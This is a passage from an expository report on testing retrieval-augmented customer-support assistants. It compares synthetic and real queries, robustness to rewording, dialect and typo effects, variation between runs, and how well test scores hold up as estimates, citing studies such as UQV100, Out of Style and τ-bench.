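These percentages don't carry over directly to a retrieval-augmented assistant, because its articles may answer questions for which nobody had created an intent. Arora and colleagues also counted every message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script as out of scope, and a current language model could answer many of those. But the percentages show how much a test can omit when it contains only questions that somebody expected.

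One customer of the mattress shop wrote, "Covid19 how can you deliver". No intent covered deliveries during the pandemic, and all four commercial chatbot platforms in the comparison classified it as a question about whether the shop delivered to a particular postcode. Even a representative sample of seed inquiries goes out of date, since one collected a few months earlier could not have included this need.

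The best system for each company correctly classified between 66.5% and 84.0% of the messages that did fit an intent, whereas such systems had scored above 90% on test messages written by paid workers. Misspellings and unusual phrasing, such as "Trail option are there" from someone asking about a trial period, probably explain part of the difference. But the training sets were also small, with at most 600 examples, and some intents overlapped so much that human annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the messages. *HINT3* therefore can't show how much of the difference came from customers' wording.

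### How many ways people word one need

To study wording on its own, researchers need searches from many people looking for the same information. For *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) gave each of 100 short stories to about 108 workers and collected the searches they wrote. After correcting the spelling and ignoring differences in capitals and final punctuation, the researchers still counted an average of 57.7 different searches per story.

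In one story, someone wants to know how to get a fishing licence for a holiday they dream of taking in Maryland. The workers wrote 53 different searches. The most common, "maryland fishing license", occurred 14 times, while 40 of the 53 occurred only once. A set with five rewordings per need can contain only a small part of this variety.

Not all 53 versions would count as paraphrases in a support test. For example, "Who can get a fishing license in maryland" is about eligibility, and the steps for applying might not answer it. People can read the same story and infer slightly different needs, so human-written versions need the same check against the reference answer as a model's rewordings.

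Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, gave 99 of the stories to GPT-3.5, along with one example story and the searches people had written for it. The model had written long searches that read like full questions when it had no example. With the example, the average length of its searches was between 4.7 and 6.0 words, close to the human average of 5.3.

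The model reproduced at most 18.7% of the searches people had typed, even when the researchers ignored word order, word endings, punctuation and common words like "the". Yet the two sets of searches found many of the same relevant documents. Of the relevant documents that either set placed in the first 100 results, 71.1% appeared for both. In the first ten results, the overlap was 43.7%.

A team could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used. The 18.7% probably understates the similarity, because the model wrote fewer versions per story than the workers did, and a larger group of workers might have typed some of the model's searches. The 71.1% combines the results of every search on a topic and goes far down the list. A support assistant usually reads only a few passages for one message, so the much lower overlap at ten results is more relevant.

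The human searches also found more distinct documents, about 191 per story across the top ten results of each search, compared with 94 to 105 for the model's searches. This is partly because there were more human searches, but the human total also grew faster with each added search.

*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* cites a later study in which newer models varied their sentence structure more than people did. The models' searches still led to different evaluation results than people's searches did, and the study concluded that language models were not yet a suitable replacement for human searchers.

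Variety in meaning may be harder for a model to imitate than variety in grammar. *RealityTest* (2026) compared 100 machine-written questions, most of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with questions people had written to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The average distance between the embeddings of the questions in each set, which is larger when the questions are less similar, was 0.53 for the machine-written set and 0.85 for the human one. Among only the people who asked directly, it was still 0.78. This agrees with Filice and colleagues' comparison of generated and real questions about Wikipedia.

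### Age, experience and first language

A team may try to add variety by asking a model to write as different kinds of customer. In the 2025 study of simulated searchers described earlier, Alaofi and colleagues asked annotators whether each rewording suited its supposed writer. The annotators accepted all the sampled voice searches and 95% of the mobile ones, but only 62% of those written as a non-native speaker, when chance alone would give 44%.

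On one of the two query collections, rewordings written as a child, a novice or a non-native speaker also retrieved worse results than the original queries, while those written as an expert or a mobile user retrieved better ones. These differences show that wording can affect how well a search works, but they aren't measurements of real groups. For example, the model made spelling mistakes when writing as a child because it was instructed to. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify whether the rewordings match what real users write. A 2024 book chapter, *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* by Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, adds that data for validating simulations of particular kinds of user, such as experts and non-experts, is not widely available.

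Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, collected some of this data from 64 people, split evenly by age (18 to 42 or over 50), by gender, and by whether they spoke only English or several languages. Each wrote a search for six of the UQV100 stories. The older participants wrote longer searches and added more words that weren't in the story. Multilingual participants phrased their searches as questions more often. The study tested dozens of such differences on a small group, so some of those it found may be due to chance.

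The finding about age also contradicts an earlier study by Sanchiz and colleagues, which found that older adults reused more words from the task description and added fewer of their own. A prompt for an "older customer" would therefore produce a different test set depending on which study it was based on.

Abu Onq and colleagues then had a language model imitate each participant. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the kinds of words that the model and the person had added to the story, such as abbreviations, names or types of source. The divergence was 0.87 when the model had no information about the person, 0.76 when it had their age, gender and language, and 0.31 when it also had an interview with them. The interviews gave the model a considerable advantage because participants were asked to explain their choice of words. Still, the small improvement from demographic details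 alone suggests that a prompt that says only "write as a 60-year-old woman" may not help much.

### Dialect

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested dialect with both synthetic and real questions. They used a collection of 112,165 questions that patients had sent to doctors online, each with the doctor's reply. A search system had to find the reply to a given question.

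For the synthetic test, software rewrote 4,999 questions with features of African American Language, the dialect also called African American English. All six search systems then ranked the right reply lower, and mean reciprocal rank, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.036 on average. For the real test, the researchers used an automatic classifier to find about 650 questions with features of the dialect and compared them with a similar number in mainstream English. The average gap was 0.061, about 1.7 times as large, although one system had a smaller gap than in the synthetic test.

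The rewriting software produced some phrases that few people would write, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", and errors like this can make a search worse regardless of dialect. Tang and colleagues therefore think the synthetic gap probably overstates the effect of dialect alone. The real questions avoid this problem, but the two groups' questions differ in content as well as dialect, since words like "periods" and "baby" were more common in one group. Some of the larger gap on real questions may therefore come from harder medical questions.

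Together they give good evidence that wording a question in the dialect lowers the rank of the right answer. They don't reliably show how large the effect is, and it could be different for refunds and deliveries. A company can use rewritten inquiries before launch to look for problems in how its assistant serves customers who write in a dialect, but it needs those customers' own messages to measure them.

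## What it means when a reworded question fails

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant answers Marta's original message about the sofa cover correctly but fails on "got a blue sofa cover, ordered grey. do i pay postage to swap it??" The new wording may have caused the failure, or it may have slightly changed what was being asked. The assistant's answers may also vary between runs, in which case it could have failed on the original message if the shop had sent it again.

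Robustness is how little an assistant's results change when customers word the same need differently. An assistant can be robust without being accurate, for example if it incorrectly tells everyone who received the wrong item to pay their own postage.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of each. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that answered more consistently across the versions tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Four of the weakest models had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, probably because each chose the same option number for every question.

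Robustness also differs from reliability in service, which depends on how often customers use each wording. If the shop tests five wordings of one request and the assistant fails on one, the assistant has handled 80% of the wordings. It helps 96% of customers if only 4% use the failing wording, but 50% if half use it.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

Suppose the shop tests 100 seed inquiries and one rewording of each. The assistant answers 80 of the seeds correctly but 68 of the rewordings, a drop of 12 points. In 18 pairs it gets only the seed right, and in 6 only the rewording.

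Part of this drop may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning, so reviewers check whether each one still fits its reference answer. They reject five. Four of these are among the 18 losses, and the assistant got both versions of the fifth question wrong. To measure variation between runs, the shop then resends the 100 seeds unchanged. This time the assistant gets 79 right, missing 6 that it had answered correctly and correctly answering 5 that it had missed.

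| | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed compared with rewording | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Explained by meaning drift | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expected from asking the same question again | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Left over for sensitivity to wording | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The shop can therefore attribute about 7 of the 12 points to the wording. This is an estimate, because it assumes that the effects add up, and a second rerun would give slightly different numbers. The result also depends on which inquiries happened to be in the sample. Without the five drifted pairs, there are 14 losses and 6 gains. A split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time even if wording made no difference on average.

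Variation between runs has little effect on the average score but a large effect on the list of failures. If p is the probability that the assistant answers a particular message correctly, the chance that it answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next is p(1 − p), or 24% when p = 0.6. The reverse is equally likely, so over many questions the losses and gains roughly cancel. But a developer who reads only the 18 losses will see about 6 that the rewording didn't cause, and can't tell from the transcripts which ones they are.

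Random variation is a bigger problem in a test that keeps only the questions the assistant answered correctly the first time. Such a test can't show gains, and a question the assistant answers correctly 60% of the time will fail 40% of the time even if nobody rewords it. *Hallucination-R1* counts failures this way, so it tests models with random sampling switched off. This helps, but answers can still vary between runs, especially when a model runs on another company's servers.

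Running both versions repeatedly can show whether the wording caused a particular failure. If the assistant gets the seed right in ten runs out of ten and a faithful rewording right in none, the wording is almost certainly responsible. If it gets the seed right six times and the rewording five, the shop has learned only that this inquiry is difficult.

### How much answers vary without rewording

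*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* measured variation between reruns as well as between paraphrases. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, to recommend products and services. They measured the overlap between two answers as the share of all the recommended brands that appeared in both.

This overlap was between 50% and 61% when the same prompt was sent again on the same day, depending on the model and its settings. It was 29% between cosmetic rewordings and 14% between rewordings that added constraints. If two lists are the same length, a 29% overlap means they share about 45% of their brands. Lists from repeated identical prompts shared 67% to 76%, so a good part of the change between paraphrases would have happened without any rewording.

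The 14% figure is harder to interpret because a constraint such as a region or type of buyer can change which recommendations are right, so a low overlap may be correct. These prompts aren't paraphrases by the standard for support tests, so only the 29% figure is of much use for judging robustness.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because the reruns used 50 prompts and the paraphrases came from about 20 other prompts, which may explain some of the gap. The study also measured how much the lists overlapped rather than whether they were correct, and two quite different lists can both be good advice.

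Newer models can also vary a lot between runs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 pieces of customer feedback and asked for the main themes. On a scale from 0 (identical themes) to 1 (no themes in common), two runs differed by 0.765 on average. For lists of five themes, that is little more than one shared theme. The difference fell to 0.104 when the system worked from a stored list of themes with the feedback already sorted into them. Summarising 1,000 comments leaves more room for variation than explaining a returns policy, so a support assistant probably varies less, but its developers need to measure this themselves.

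Reruns aren't always a sufficient baseline. If the shop wants to know whether its assistant treats angry customers worse, it should also compare the angry messages with calm rewordings, because any rewording might lower the score. *Compared to What?* (2026) used both baselines to test targeted changes to prompts. Of 14 effects that exceeded the variation between reruns, 12 were indistinguishable from the effect of harmless paraphrasing.

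### Informal, polite and misspelled questions

*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of rewording in retrieval-augmented systems. It used four public question sets: PopQA and EntityQuestions, which contain simple factual questions, and MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which come from real searches on Bing and Google. For each set, GPT-4o mini rewrote 5,000 questions to be less formal, 5,000 to be harder to read and 5,000 to be more polite, using three prompts for each change. Software also added typos, or translated questions into Afrikaans and back to introduce grammatical errors.

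The researchers searched with two dense retrievers, Contriever and the newer ModernBERT Embed, and passed the results to nine open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured search quality with Recall@5, which, much like Hit@5, depends on whether the top five passages contain the answer. The table gives the relative drop in Recall@5 for the informal rewrites.

| Question set | Contriever | ModernBERT |
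|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 40.4% | 15.6% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Natural Questions | 15.3% | 9.5% |
| EntityQuestions | 10.7% | 8.0% |

The widely quoted 40% drop in recall is twice the next largest. It is also a relative drop from a low starting point, since recall fell from about 25% to 15%, or 10 percentage points. On average across all the question sets and both retrievers, round-trip translation lowered recall by 19.6%, typos by 18.5%, and politeness by only 6.5%. With Contriever on Natural Questions, politeness lowered it by barely 1%.

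Rewording caused larger losses in systems with retrieval. On PopQA, it lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% when the models answered from memory. Cao and colleagues conclude that search errors carry over into the answer, which is plausible. But models can answer only some of the questions from memory, probably those on better-known subjects, so the two percentages may be based on questions of different difficulty.

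The informal rewrites were also 13.65 tokens longer than the originals on average. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" The students in Warsaw were informal in a different way, typing very short messages like "Timetable?" The rewriting study therefore shows how chatty padding affects a search but provides little evidence about messages that short. Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the drops, because round-trip translation shortened the questions slightly and still caused a drop. That shows a drop can happen without added length, but the extra words could still have contributed to the drop for the informal rewrites.

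### How much of the drop is really due to wording

Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites that weren't similar enough to the original, and two annotators then checked a sample of 250. The paper reports that 94.67% of these kept the original answer. That figure matches the average for the 150 rewrites from Natural Questions. The average for the other 100, from EntityQuestions, was about 97%. The annotators checked none from MS MARCO, where the largest drop occurred.

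One of the published MS MARCO examples seems to have changed meaning when it was reworded. The original search was "complex carbohydrates are stored in animals in the form of", and the answer is glycogen. In the polite version, the question became "how complex carbohydrates are stored in animals", so a correct reply could describe storage in the liver and muscles without naming glycogen.

For Natural Questions, the check can be compared with the drop in score. The table gives the relative drop for one combination, ModernBERT with the largest Qwen model. Answer match counts a response as correct if it contains the expected text.

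| Rewrite | Kept the original answer | Drop by answer match | Drop by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less readable | 100% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| Less formal | 90.0% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Typos | 86.7% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| More polite | 100% | 5.5% | 4.4% |

If every drifted question fails, 10% drift lowers the score by about 10% of its original value. Drift could therefore explain the whole drop for informal and misspelled questions. It is unlikely to explain the drops for less readable or translated questions, so those drops are better evidence that the system is sensitive to wording. The shares of drifted questions are rough estimates because the annotators saw only about 30 rewrites of each kind and used a strict rule for typos, rejecting any name with more than two changed characters.

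Random variation matters less here. The models generated their answers with some randomness, but its effect should mostly average out over thousands of questions.

How answers are marked matters more. On the informal MS MARCO questions, the drop for this combination was 20.7% by answer match and 4.1% by the LLM judge. An informal question may lead to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which varied the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves, similarly found that much of the reported sensitivity of language models came from rigid answer matching. But rigid matching doesn't explain every drop. On PopQA, drops were slightly larger by the LLM judge than by answer match for four of the five kinds of rewrite.

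### Which part of the assistant failed

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the search and the language model both separately and together. They made five versions of each question for each kind of change. They used GPT-4o to make questions more formal, make them more ambiguous or add redundant information, and used software to misspell 10% or 25% of the words. Some of their Recall@5 results, in percent, are below. BGE is a dense retriever, and BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

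| Version | BGE, Natural Questions | BM25, Natural Questions | BGE, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| More formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| Redundant information | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| More ambiguous | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

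Redundant information hurt BM25 the most on BioASQ, turning its 9-point lead over BGE into an 8-point deficit. This could matter for long support emails, since BM25 counts every matching word, including those in details unrelated to the customer's question. However, the study's redundant text reads more like an encyclopedia than an email. For example, a question about the dates of the Cannes film festival gained a description of the festival and of the "picturesque city of Cannes in France".

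The ambiguous versions are poor evidence about robustness. The prompt told GPT-4o to make each question "unclear to answer", so the best reply may have been a clarifying question.

Perçin and colleagues then gave the language models only the correct documents, to rule out search failures. The models now mostly coped with typos in 10% of the words, which suggests that the search causes many failures on misspelled questions. But redundant information still made them perform much worse on BioASQ, where they had trouble with the question itself. When a reworded inquiry fails repeatedly, a support team can run the same check by giving the assistant the right article directly. If the assistant then answers correctly, the problem is in the search.

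When a reworded question fails, the right article may still be in the results but ranked too low. In *Out of Style*, typos lowered Contriever's recall by 22.2% for the top five passages and by 12.0% for the top 100. Some of the right passages had only moved down the list, where a reranker might still find them.

Some assistants also decide whether to search, and wording can affect that decision. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions. The new versions changed QwQ-32B's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. In one test with a dense retriever, the model's accuracy was 59.2% on the original questions, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% on the versions written by people.

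People often change several features at once, such as tone, length and spelling, so rewrites that vary one feature at a time may be easier than real messages. But people reworded only a fifth of the questions in each set, so some of the difference may come from which questions those were.

### When scores fall but rankings hold

In the multiple-choice study, most of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of them did. An average model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

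The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order, ignoring ties. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart to change places. Two versions of a support assistant with nearly equal scores could easily change places.

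Lunardi and colleagues also suggest that some models may have seen the original benchmark questions in training. If so, part of the drop on reworded questions comes from inflated scores on the originals. Their evidence is weak, since drops were only slightly more common on older benchmarks and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Models are less likely to have seen a company's private support messages, which is one reason to expect smaller drops on those than on public benchmarks.

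### Searching for the worst wording

Some tests deliberately look for a rewording that makes a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* trained a small language model to do this by rewarding it for paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. The paper then gave GPT-5 the small model's paraphrases of simple factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. GPT-5 got 9.8% of the questions wrong when given one paraphrase of each, and 25.3% wrong at least once when given five.

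Neither figure is a failure rate for real users. The second is higher only because GPT-5 had more chances to fail, and it would keep rising with more paraphrases. If a question has a 2% chance of failing with each new wording, trying 50 wordings will produce at least one failure about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

How the results are summarised matters just as much. To test another model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers generated eight paraphrases of each question and kept those that preserved the meaning. The model answered 21.2% of individual paraphrases correctly. It got every paraphrase right for only 6.1% of questions, and at least one right for 38.3%.

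Such a search may also find wordings that nobody uses. The prompt for the paraphrasing model suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which are unusual in messages about sofa covers. A team can't use the number of failures to estimate the share of customers affected unless it knows how often customers write each version.

A search for failures also tends to collect faulty test items, because a rewording that changes the question is especially likely to get a "wrong" answer. Human reviewers judged that 83% of a sample of the paraphrases kept the original meaning, while the LLM judge had accepted 87% of the full set. Suppose that 4 in every 100 accepted rewordings changed the question and all 4 fail, and that another 6 fail because of their wording. Then 40% of the failures on the team's list are mistakes in the test.

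The search is still a good way to find faults, since one faithful rewording that fails repeatedly proves that a fault exists. The team can then check its logs for customers who write that way. If the assistant fails whenever someone writes "swap" instead of "return", and 8% of customers with a wrong item do so, that fault is worth fixing before one that appears only with a double negative.

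## When synthetic tests overstate reliability and when they understate it

A team can fix a fault without knowing how many customers it affects, but it needs to know that before promising a level of service. If the furniture shop's assistant passes 95% of its synthetic inquiries, the manager can't conclude from that alone that it will serve 95% of customers.

*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's apparent effectiveness, which is its score on a test, from its actual effectiveness for the people who use it. The more closely the two agree, the more valid the test. The paper gives an example from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, where several teams in the early web search contests concluded that links between pages didn't help rank them. Links are extremely useful for web search, but TREC's tasks and its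 criteria for a relevant page didn't resemble the way people used the web.

### What the manager is assuming

The manager's conclusion depends on six assumptions, and each can fail in either direction.

| Assumption | The score is too high if | The score is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have the same needs | the test omits questions that no article answers | the test includes obscure questions that nobody asks |
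| The needs occur in the same proportions | easy topics take up too much of the test | hard topics take up too much of the test |
| Customers use the same kind of wording | the questions borrow terms from the articles | the questions are vaguer or more convoluted than real ones |
| The reference answers are correct | the reference and the assistant repeat the same outdated article | a rewording has drifted away from its reference |
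| The scoring is fair | the judge accepts an answer with a missing step | the judge rejects a correct answer in other words |
| One turn is enough | customers leave out details that the test message includes | customers could clear up a misunderstanding in a second message |

Customer needs missing from the synthetic test usually make the score too high, because the articles can't answer many of the missing inquiries. If 12% of the shop's real inquiries are of this kind, the assistant should hand all of them to a person. If it hands over only half, and the 95% score is right for the rest of the inquiries, it handles 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 50% = 89.6% of all inquiries correctly.

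Synthetic queries can make a system seem more or less reliable than it is. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, search did far better on generated questions than on students' own questions, except those about class schedules. In *The Coverage Illusion*, search without help from a language model looked worse on synthetic queries than on real ones. This is because encyclopedia readers often type just the name of a topic, which matches the right article directly.

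A wrong reference answer usually causes a correct response to be marked wrong, but it can also hide a mistake. If 8% of the references are wrong and the assistant still scores 95%, it must have matched a wrong reference on at least 3% of the items. This can easily happen when the test and the assistant rely on the same outdated article. For Wix's expert-answered questions, Cohen and colleagues told the experts to copy from the help articles as much as possible and add nothing from their own experience. This makes the references consistent, but an assistant can score well by repeating an article that no longer helps the customer.

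A judge is likely to be too lenient if it has the same weaknesses as the assistant. Thomas and colleagues describe an extreme case from TREC in 2024. Clarke and Dietz knew that the organisers were using an automatic judge called UMBRELA, so they submitted a system that ordered its results by UMBRELA's ratings, and it scored well. A support team risks a milder version of this problem when the same language model writes the answers and marks them.

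Testing only one turn may understate the reliability of an assistant that recovers well. If the assistant resolves 80% of cases on the first message and half of the rest after a follow-up, it resolves 90% overall. But a customer who doesn't realise that the answer is wrong won't send a follow-up.

Even if all six assumptions hold and 95% of inquiries get a good answer, the share of customers who get a good answer every time may be lower. If every customer sends three inquiries a year, that share is between 85% and 95%, depending on whether the failures affect different customers or the same ones. Thomas and colleagues report that the results of live experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing differed by 20% depending on whether the analysis grouped the data by interaction, session or person.

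Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out, so correcting only one can make the score less accurate. If leaked wording adds 8 points and faulty references take away 6, the score is 2 points too high. If the team then corrects only the references, the score will be 8 points too high.

### Model rewordings and real users' questions

*Iterate Until Retrieved* makes the most direct comparison between a model's rewordings and other people's questions about the same thing. It studied assistants that answer product questions for support engineers and similar staff at software companies. When a user reported a factual mistake, the system wrote a short correction and added it to the knowledge base. In the paper's example, a user asked why an analyst couldn't reset a teammate's password, and the assistant wrongly replied that anyone with access to the admin panel could. The correction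 was that only a "Workspace Owner" can.

The researchers took 100 corrections from seven companies and measured how often the assistant found and cited them when asked about the same point again. They tested it with 110 questions from the companies' logs and 300 that GPT-5.4 had written, three for each original question. They compared five ways of storing a correction. The simplest stored only the correction, while the others added questions that it answers, to make it easier to find. The last method started with such questions, tested the correction on the assistant, and rewrote it after each failure, up to three times.

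In the table, retrieval is the percentage of questions for which the language model received the correction, and citation is the percentage for which the answer cited the correction. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Stored in the knowledge base | Retrieval, real | Retrieval, model-written | Gap | Citation, real | Citation, model-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correction only | 52.3 | 64.1 | 11.8 | 41.3 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
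| B. With a rewording of the original question | 67.0 | 76.1 | 9.1 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 17.8 |
| C. With five questions invented by a model | 67.8 | 86.4 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 25.0 |
| D. With one rewording and four invented questions | 72.9 | 89.4 | 16.5 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| E. Like D, then tested and rewritten | 77.3 | 93.7 | 16.4 | 68.1 | 86.1 | 18.0 |

All five methods did better on the model-written questions. Method E missed a citation about one time in seven on those and nearly one time in three on real questions, so a team that tested it only on model-written questions would have overestimated its reliability. With only 110 real questions, each citation gap is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, but gaps of this size across all five methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

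The five methods ranked in the same order on both sets of questions. But changing from B to C raised citation by 8.5 points on the model-written questions and by only 1.3 on the real ones, which is less than the variation between runs.

The citation gap is widest for C and D, averaging 23.8 points compared with 16.9 for A and B. In C and D, the knowledge base itself contains several questions that a model guessed users would ask. These questions probably widen the gap because they are closer to another model's rewordings than to what users type, so storing them helps most on a model-written test.

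Method E's gap is only 18.0 points, even though it also stores invented questions. But its citation rate on the model-written questions was already 86.1%, which leaves less room for a gap. Comparing failure rates avoids this problem. The assistant failed to cite the correction 1.4 times as often on real questions as on model-written ones with method A, 1.6 times as often with B, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as often with C, D and E.

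### How the choice of real questions affects the gap

The researchers selected the 110 real questions by requiring an embedding similarity above 0.75 to an original question and a reranker score above 0.85. This selection could have made the gap too small or too large.

The estimate could be too small because the selection leaves out users who asked about the same thing in very different words. The assistant searches with embeddings and a reranker, so it would probably have had the most trouble with those users.

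The gap could be too large because similar questions sometimes need different answers. A user who wants to reset their own password may write something very close to a question about resetting a teammate's. The assistant would be right to ignore the correction, but the test would count this as a failure. For such mismatches to explain the whole citation gap for method C, they would have to make up about a third of the 110 questions (1 − 52.0/77.0), which seems high after two filters. Still, the paper describes a manual spot check of the model-written questions but not of the real ones, and a person could read all 110 in a few hours.

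Two other differences between the sets may matter. GPT-5.4 wrote its questions with vocabulary from each company's documents, which probably made the corrections easier to find. It also wrote three questions for each correction, while the real set has more questions about whatever users asked most often. Comparing the sets only on corrections that appear in both, and weighting each correction equally, would remove the second difference.

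The paper also tested the 100 original questions, which matters for teams that reword their own logs. Citation was only 0.4 to 3.3 points lower for the model's rewordings than for the originals, depending on the storage method, but 19 to 28 points lower for other users' questions. The originals had an advantage because the system had written each correction in response to one of them. The rewordings apparently kept most of that advantage, unlike other users' questions.

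A furniture shop whose articles existed before Marta's message would not have this problem, so its gap might be smaller. It would have a similar problem if its developers had adjusted the assistant until it handled the seed inquiries well. The assistant would then probably handle rewordings of those seeds well too, and the shop would need inquiries from other customers to find out whether it had improved more generally.

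The companies' longer messages were harder still. A second assistant, which reads whole support tickets, retrieved the plain correction for 35.1% of the tickets, while the first assistant retrieved it for 67.6% of the original questions. The researchers point out that tickets contain filler and often raise several issues at once. Neat one-sentence rewordings would not test for this difficulty.

### Three sets of questions at Wix

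Cohen and colleagues tested the same assistants on questions generated from Wix's help articles, on real inquiries, and on questions that a model had condensed from real support chats. For each question, either BM25 or the dense retriever E5 retrieved five articles. GPT-4o graded how much of the reference answer the articles contained (context recall) and how well the assistant's answer matched the reference.

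| | Generated from articles | Real inquiries | Condensed from chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 6,221 | 200 | 200 |
| Median question length, in tokens | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Median reference answer length, in tokens | 130 | 172 | 50 |
| Answers that need more than one article | 0% | 27% | 14% |
| Context recall with BM25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Context recall with E5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
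| Answer score with BM25 and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Answer score with BM25 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The generated questions overstated how well the search worked on real inquiries, by 22 points with BM25 and 16 with E5. This is partly because each generated question has a reference answer that comes from a single article, so a search that finds that article has found everything. Answering a real inquiry may require two articles, and a search that finds only one of them scores lower however the customer words the question.

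This could matter a lot. If BM25 had found the right article for the 73% of real inquiries that need only one, and nothing for the rest, its context recall would have been 0.73, which is the actual result. It must have found something for many of the others, so it can't have been perfect on the single-article inquiries. But the calculation shows that the 22-point gap doesn't measure the effect of wording.

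The gap is also much smaller for the final answers: 3 points with GPT-4o and 13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of Wix's public help pages, which would let it answer when the search failed. It also graded its own answers. Two teams could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how far to trust the same synthetic set if one reports only a search score and the other only an answer score.

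Model-written questions aren't always easier than real inquiries. A model wrote the questions condensed from chats, yet BM25's context recall was 18 points lower on them than on real inquiries. The need for several articles can't explain this, since fewer of the condensed questions than real inquiries need more than one. Even if BM25 had found nothing for the 14% that do, its overall recall of 0.55 would imply an average of 0.55/0.86 = 0.64 on the rest, far below its 0.95 on the generated questions, which all need one article.

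Faulty items are not an obvious explanation either. The team had removed questions that were ambiguous or that the articles couldn't answer, and annotators had followed the steps in every remaining answer to make sure they worked. If anything, this should have made the set easier.

The questions are short, which probably explains some of the difference. At a median of 12 tokens, they give a keyword search few terms to match, and the model may have dropped details from the chat that would have identified the right article. The reference answers are also short, so one missing fact is a larger share of the answer. People who need a long chat to solve a problem may also have harder problems.

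The difficulty of a synthetic question therefore seems to depend less on whether a model wrote it than on what text the model was given and what it left out. A question written from the article tends to include terms that make the article easy to find, but summarising a long chat into a question can drop details that the search needs.

Each of the three sets covers different needs, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of wording. But the data are public, and every real inquiry lists the articles that answer it. A researcher could compare each real inquiry that one article answers with the question GPT-4o generated from that article, which would at least keep the search target the same.

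### When people take the simulator's place

Single questions leave out the rest of the conversation, so some tests use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer over several turns. Two studies replaced the simulator with people in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant serves the customers of an airline and an online shop. The customer gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. At the end, a program checks whether the assistant made the right changes to the company's records. These assistants mostly look up and change orders and bookings, so the results may differ for assistants that answer from help articles.

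Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. When 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks, most of the general-purpose models among them produced a higher success rate than people did, up to 77.8%.

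The simulators were easier for the assistant to serve than people were. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. When the assistant asked one participant for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

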